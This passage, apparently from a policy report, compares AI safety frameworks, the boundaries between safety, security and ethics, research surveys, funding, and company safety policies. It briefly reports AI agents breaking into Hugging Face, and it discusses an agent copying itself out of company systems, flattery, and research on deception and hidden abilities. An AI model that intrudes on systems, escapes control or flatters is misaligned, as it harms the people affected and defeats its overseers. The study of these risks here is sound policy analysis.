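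The countries would also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Triolo suggested that an agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. With a lower threshold, governments would get earlier warnings but would have to admit more failures to a rival.

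On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. This exchange would be more ambitious than the incident channel because it could include elicitation methods, which would be much harder to share than general advice on documenting a test.

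Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is a political commitment and involves no shared research. Press accounts of the summit describe no joint test or working incident channel. It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting.

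Competition over chips could make further progress difficult. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that the governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere for AI talks. The September discussion was part of the trade talks, where a dispute over chips is much more likely to disrupt it.

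## How the frameworks differ in scope and how research effort compares

American and Chinese officials may agree that AI needs better testing but have different systems and harms in mind. The table compares the seven main frameworks by which systems and harms they cover, who they are for, and how binding they are.

| Framework | Divides the work by | Systems covered | Harms covered | Intended user | Legal force | Leaves out |
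| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore Consensus (2026) | Kind of work | General-purpose AI | Any, from flattery to loss of control | Researchers and funders | None | AI policy research |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Type of risk | General-purpose AI | Risks that arise at the frontier | Policymakers | None | Recommendations, bias, privacy, copyright |
| China's framework | Type of risk | All AI | Very broad, including political content and job losses | Regulators, standards bodies, developers | None, but binding rules can follow | An order of priority among the risks |
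| NIST framework | Management task | All AI | Whatever the organisation identifies | Anyone who builds or uses AI | None | Compulsory controls and limits on risk |
| EU Code (safety chapter) | Legal duty | The most advanced general-purpose models | Large-scale "systemic" risks | Companies that provide those models | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are law | Most societal resilience |
| UK institute's agenda | The institute's mission | Mainly the most advanced AI | Severe harm, crime, threats to national security | The institute and its partners | None | Bias |
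| America's AI Action Plan | Policy goal | All AI | Mainly unreliable systems and threats to national security | Federal agencies | None for companies | Budgets |

The Chinese and NIST frameworks cover accidents such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. The Singapore Consensus, the International AI Safety Report and the EU Code leave this example out because the car is not general-purpose AI. The Code has the most legal weight and one of the narrowest scopes. The two are probably related, because a regulator can enforce detailed duties on a few large companies much more easily than on every hospital that uses AI.

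### Sexual deepfakes and loss of control

Sexual deepfakes and a full loss of control over AI show what these choices mean in practice. A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. They are already common, each one harms a particular person, and a fairly modest model can produce them. Casper and Mindermann attribute the recent increase to open models that can make video deepfakes and to commercial providers without effective safeguards. A full loss of control has never happened, could harm everyone, and would require a very capable system.

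| Framework | Sexual deepfakes | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore Consensus | Central, under one of seven policy headings | Central, under another of the seven |
| International AI Safety Report | Included, as misuse | Central, as a malfunction |
| China's framework | Marginal: no entry of their own in version 1.0, though measures for labelling AI content apply | Marginal in 2024, prominent by 2026 |
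| NIST framework | Included: abusive imagery is one of 12 risks in the generative AI profile | Absent from those 12 risks |
| EU Code | Absent from the risks that every company must assess | Central, as one of those risks |
| UK institute's agenda | Partly included, through work on crime | Central, with several teams |
| America's AI Action Plan | Marginal | Marginal, through research on control |

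A framework's organising principle only partly explains how much attention it gives each risk. China's framework has always classified risks by type, but it now gives loss of control much more attention than it did in 2024, so the committee's judgement must have changed.

The EU Code omits deepfakes mainly because of its legal basis. Its duties apply to the most advanced models, but an app that "undresses" people in photographs may run on a small one. The AI Act separately requires labels on deepfakes, and a company that signs the Code can still add deepfakes to its own list of risks.

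Politics had more influence in Britain and the United States. The British government made crime a priority when it renamed its institute, and it included images of child sexual abuse in the new crime team's subjects. But the team's first published tests covered only text, so they did not measure whether models would produce such images. The American plan notes the existing law against non-consensual sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, and its own proposals on deepfakes are about fake evidence in court. It supports research on controlling AI, but mainly to make AI reliable enough for the government to use.

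The NIST profile has a gap on loss of control because most organisations that use the framework could not cause it. They are more like a hospital with a chatbot than a frontier developer. NIST has since addressed the subject by helping to write practices for agents that act without instruction.

How the Singapore Consensus organises research affects how easy the work is to find. For deepfakes, Casper and Mindermann direct policymakers to the sections on risk assessment, development and societal resilience, but not control. For loss of control, they point to risk assessment, control and societal resilience, but not development. Leaving out development is odd because it includes alignment research, which aims to build systems that would not try to escape control.

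### Where safety ends and security begins

The UK institute could replace "safety" with "security" in its name and keep most of its research partly because people use both words loosely. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose to separate them by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

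Accidents and attacks call for different tools, and often for people with different training. For example, if Alice sends Bob a message, she can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that Bob can detect accidental errors in transmission. But an attacker, Eve, can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

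The two hazards are hard to classify this way. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake with an unprotected open-weight model intends the harm, so it is not a safety failure by this definition. But it is not clearly a security failure either, because he does not attack the model, which does what he asks. It would be a security failure if he had to trick a commercial model into making the same image. Lin and colleagues say that misuse often lies where safety and security overlap. That is fair, but it doesn't settle which government team should deal with deepfakes.

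An agent that copies itself out of a company's computers is also hard to classify as a safety or security problem. Nobody intended the escape, which suggests a safety problem, but the company would try to prevent it with access limits and monitoring, which are security tools. Lin and colleagues list only human adversaries: hackers, criminals, governments and malicious insiders. But researchers in AI control treat the AI system itself as a possible adversary.

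The International AI Safety Report uses "safety" broadly enough to include malicious use. Lin and colleagues accept this broad usage for public debate and high-level policy but find it too imprecise for research. They are right that a funder needs to know whether a project is meant to prevent accidents or stop attackers, but the funder can ask that directly without settling what "safety" means.

### Where safety ends and ethics begins

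The boundary with AI ethics is more contentious because researchers in the two fields compete for money and attention. Ethics researchers mostly study harm from systems already in use, such as biased decisions that people cannot appeal. Safety researchers focus more on what very capable systems might do.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe an argument against each field. Critics of safety research say it takes talent and money away from people whom AI is harming now to prevent catastrophes that may never happen. Critics of ethics research say demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

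Neither argument works well for sexual deepfakes. Victims are being harmed now, and the remedies include ordinary safety engineering, such as filtering training data and making safeguards hard to remove. Both arguments are stronger for bias, which some frameworks include and others have dropped. Roytburg and Miller complain that landmark international safety reports largely neglect bias, citing the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. The complaint is a little unfair to that edition, which did discuss bias, but it is accurate for the 2026 edition.

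### How separate the two research communities are

Roytburg and Miller also measured the divide between safety and ethics research. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

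Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field. They describe these authors as exclusively focused on safety or ethics, but that cannot be right for the whole network, because by their own definitions 51% of authors had a mixed record. An author with only safety papers also cannot share a paper with an author who has only ethics papers, because the shared paper would change at least one of their records. Collaborations across fields must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation presumably assigned to one field or the other. The 83.1% figure still suggests that people mostly work with others who have similar interests, but not that the communities are isolated from each other.

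Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors through a chain of no more than five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. This shows a real but moderate separation between the two groups.

They also call the links between the fields extremely fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. With the field labels shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist even if the two fields were thoroughly mixed.

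Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two specialist conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They then used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas.

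95.4% of papers did not engage substantially with the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 mainly attacked the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field (1.48% against 0.34%), but such attacks were rare in both fields.

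Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper about a flaw in a training algorithm may leave out ethics because it isn't relevant. The scoring was also uncertain. Agreement between the researchers and the model was only moderate at first, and it improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores. They checked 100 of the more than 3,300 papers scored as disengaged, so they may have missed some that do connect the fields.

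Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's choice of sources may also exaggerate the divide. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and only 2.5% of the papers come from specialist conferences on ethics and society. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics sample leaves out ethics researchers who publish at the large general conferences, who may have more in common with safety researchers.

Both fields study how to learn people's values and build them into AI, how to explain a system's decisions, and how to make benchmarks more reliable. About a third of the papers that seriously connect the fields deal with moral reasoning, while none deal with robustness to attacks. A funder who wants the two communities to work together should probably start with the question of whose values a system should follow.

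### What experts would fund first

The Singapore Consensus doesn't rank its research topics, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to rank a similar list by surveying experts. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. (A different O'Brien led the data-filtering experiment.) Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded.

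They rated each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The overall score is the product of the two averages, so the maximum is 25.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People who rated importance |
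| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

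The exact order means very little with so few ratings. If one of the three people who rated the top area 5 for importance had rated it 4, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have dropped to third. The published top 15 is also supposed to contain only areas that average at least 4 on both measures, but two average less than 4 on tractability.

Some broader patterns are more credible. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, more than rated any other area, and it still ranked sixth. Evaluation and monitoring generally ranked high, while theory about how neural networks learn ranked low. Respondents chose which areas to rate, so they may have favoured their own specialities. This can't be checked because the responses were anonymous.

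Some of the results also follow from the survey's definitions. The two-year horizon counts against theory. The threshold for importance, set in deaths and damage, counts against work on sexual deepfakes, which do great harm to individuals but rarely kill anyone. The survey left out most work on societal resilience because it focused on the model and its immediate surroundings, so it cannot show whether the fourth area of the Singapore Consensus deserves more money than the other three.

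Several security measures scored high on importance but low on tractability. Access control, for example, averaged 4.75 on importance and 2.75 on tractability. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* similarly reports that the most cost-effective work is on shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response, while the most important work often needs governments or difficult technical research. Irregular is a security company and benefits from attention to the subject, but the two rankings agree, which suggests that small grants will not be enough for some of the most important work.

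### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to a single topic. The table compares some of these topics with the survey's top 15, though the categories do not match exactly.

| Topic | Company papers (of 80) | Related areas in the survey's top 15 |
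| --- | --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | No close match |
| Interpretability | 19 | 12th and 13th |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 14th, among others |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 | 7th, 8th and 11th |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 15th |

Companies published more on human feedback, which also improves their products, than on any other area. They published nothing specifically on the safety of interacting AI systems, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect commercial incentives to lead to much more of this work. That is a reason to pay researchers outside the companies to do it, but the publication counts are now old. Research on AI control was just beginning in 2024, and Google DeepMind has since endorsed it.

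A count of papers also misses work that companies don't publish. A company has good reason to withhold details of a defence that could help attackers get around it, or a training method that competitors could copy. It may therefore do much more work on some topics than it publishes.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger sample of 1,178 safety and reliability papers, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, has declined. It also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation and addictive features. In the Singapore Consensus's terms, companies published mostly on development and risk assessment, and much less on what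 happens after release.

One likely reason is that academics can test open-weight models but cannot see how millions of people use commercial chatbots. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more of this usage data, which would especially help with studying flattery, since it often develops over long private conversations.

### Where the money comes from

Funding figures are less informative because funders rarely break them down by topic. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (which includes training new researchers). That total does not show how the money was divided among interpretability, testing and control.

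The other private funders are much smaller. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million, of which 86%, or roughly $29 million, went to AI. These totals include different things, and some of the money may not be for technical research. Still, the preferences of one foundation probably matter more to independent researchers than any framework's list of topics.

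Some of that foundation's spending does go to subjects close to those the surveyed experts rated highly. In early 2025 it offered $40 million for research in 21 areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. It has also given $25 million for tests of how well AI agents do realistic tasks.

### What companies promise to do

Company safety frameworks are evidence of companies' commitments, but not of their research spending. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

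The study also calculates what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had on each criterion.

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Score with every best practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies could improve without any new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Even the best practices scored only 39% on risk analysis, probably in part because the science is less mature.

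Loss of control is central to most of the public frameworks, but the companies' planned safeguards against it are very underdeveloped. Most companies describe research they would like to see rather than measures they will take. Most also score close to zero on looking for unknown risks, even though that is how they might discover another unexpected problem like GPT-4o's flattery.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careless company could score higher than a careful one with a vague policy. The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the assessment, so a company that manages risk differently may lose marks for that. Low scores still matter because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised. In California, a large developer that violates its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per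 violation, though this could discourage companies from making precise promises.

### Whether frameworks change what researchers do

Researchers put effort into some of the stated priorities, such as testing for dangerous abilities, and neglect others, such as interactions between AI systems. This pattern doesn't show that any framework influenced them. The company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were published at least nine months before the first Singapore Consensus, and the expert survey closed two months before it.

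Companies' research can also influence the frameworks. Some topics in the 2025 Singapore Consensus probably match the companies' work because they came from the companies' research lists. Events may affect both frameworks and research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers had an obvious reason to study how agents cooperate, whether or not a framework included the topic.

Companies' own safety frameworks are more likely to show the influence of government frameworks. Twelve companies published theirs after the 2024 Seoul summit of governments, although Anthropic and OpenAI had published versions in 2023. A researcher could score the policies again and compare companies that signed the EU Code with companies that did not, such as Meta. If the signatories improved mainly on things the Code requires, such as separating the executive who monitors risk from product development,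 the Code would be a plausible cause, although the signatories may already have been planning those changes.
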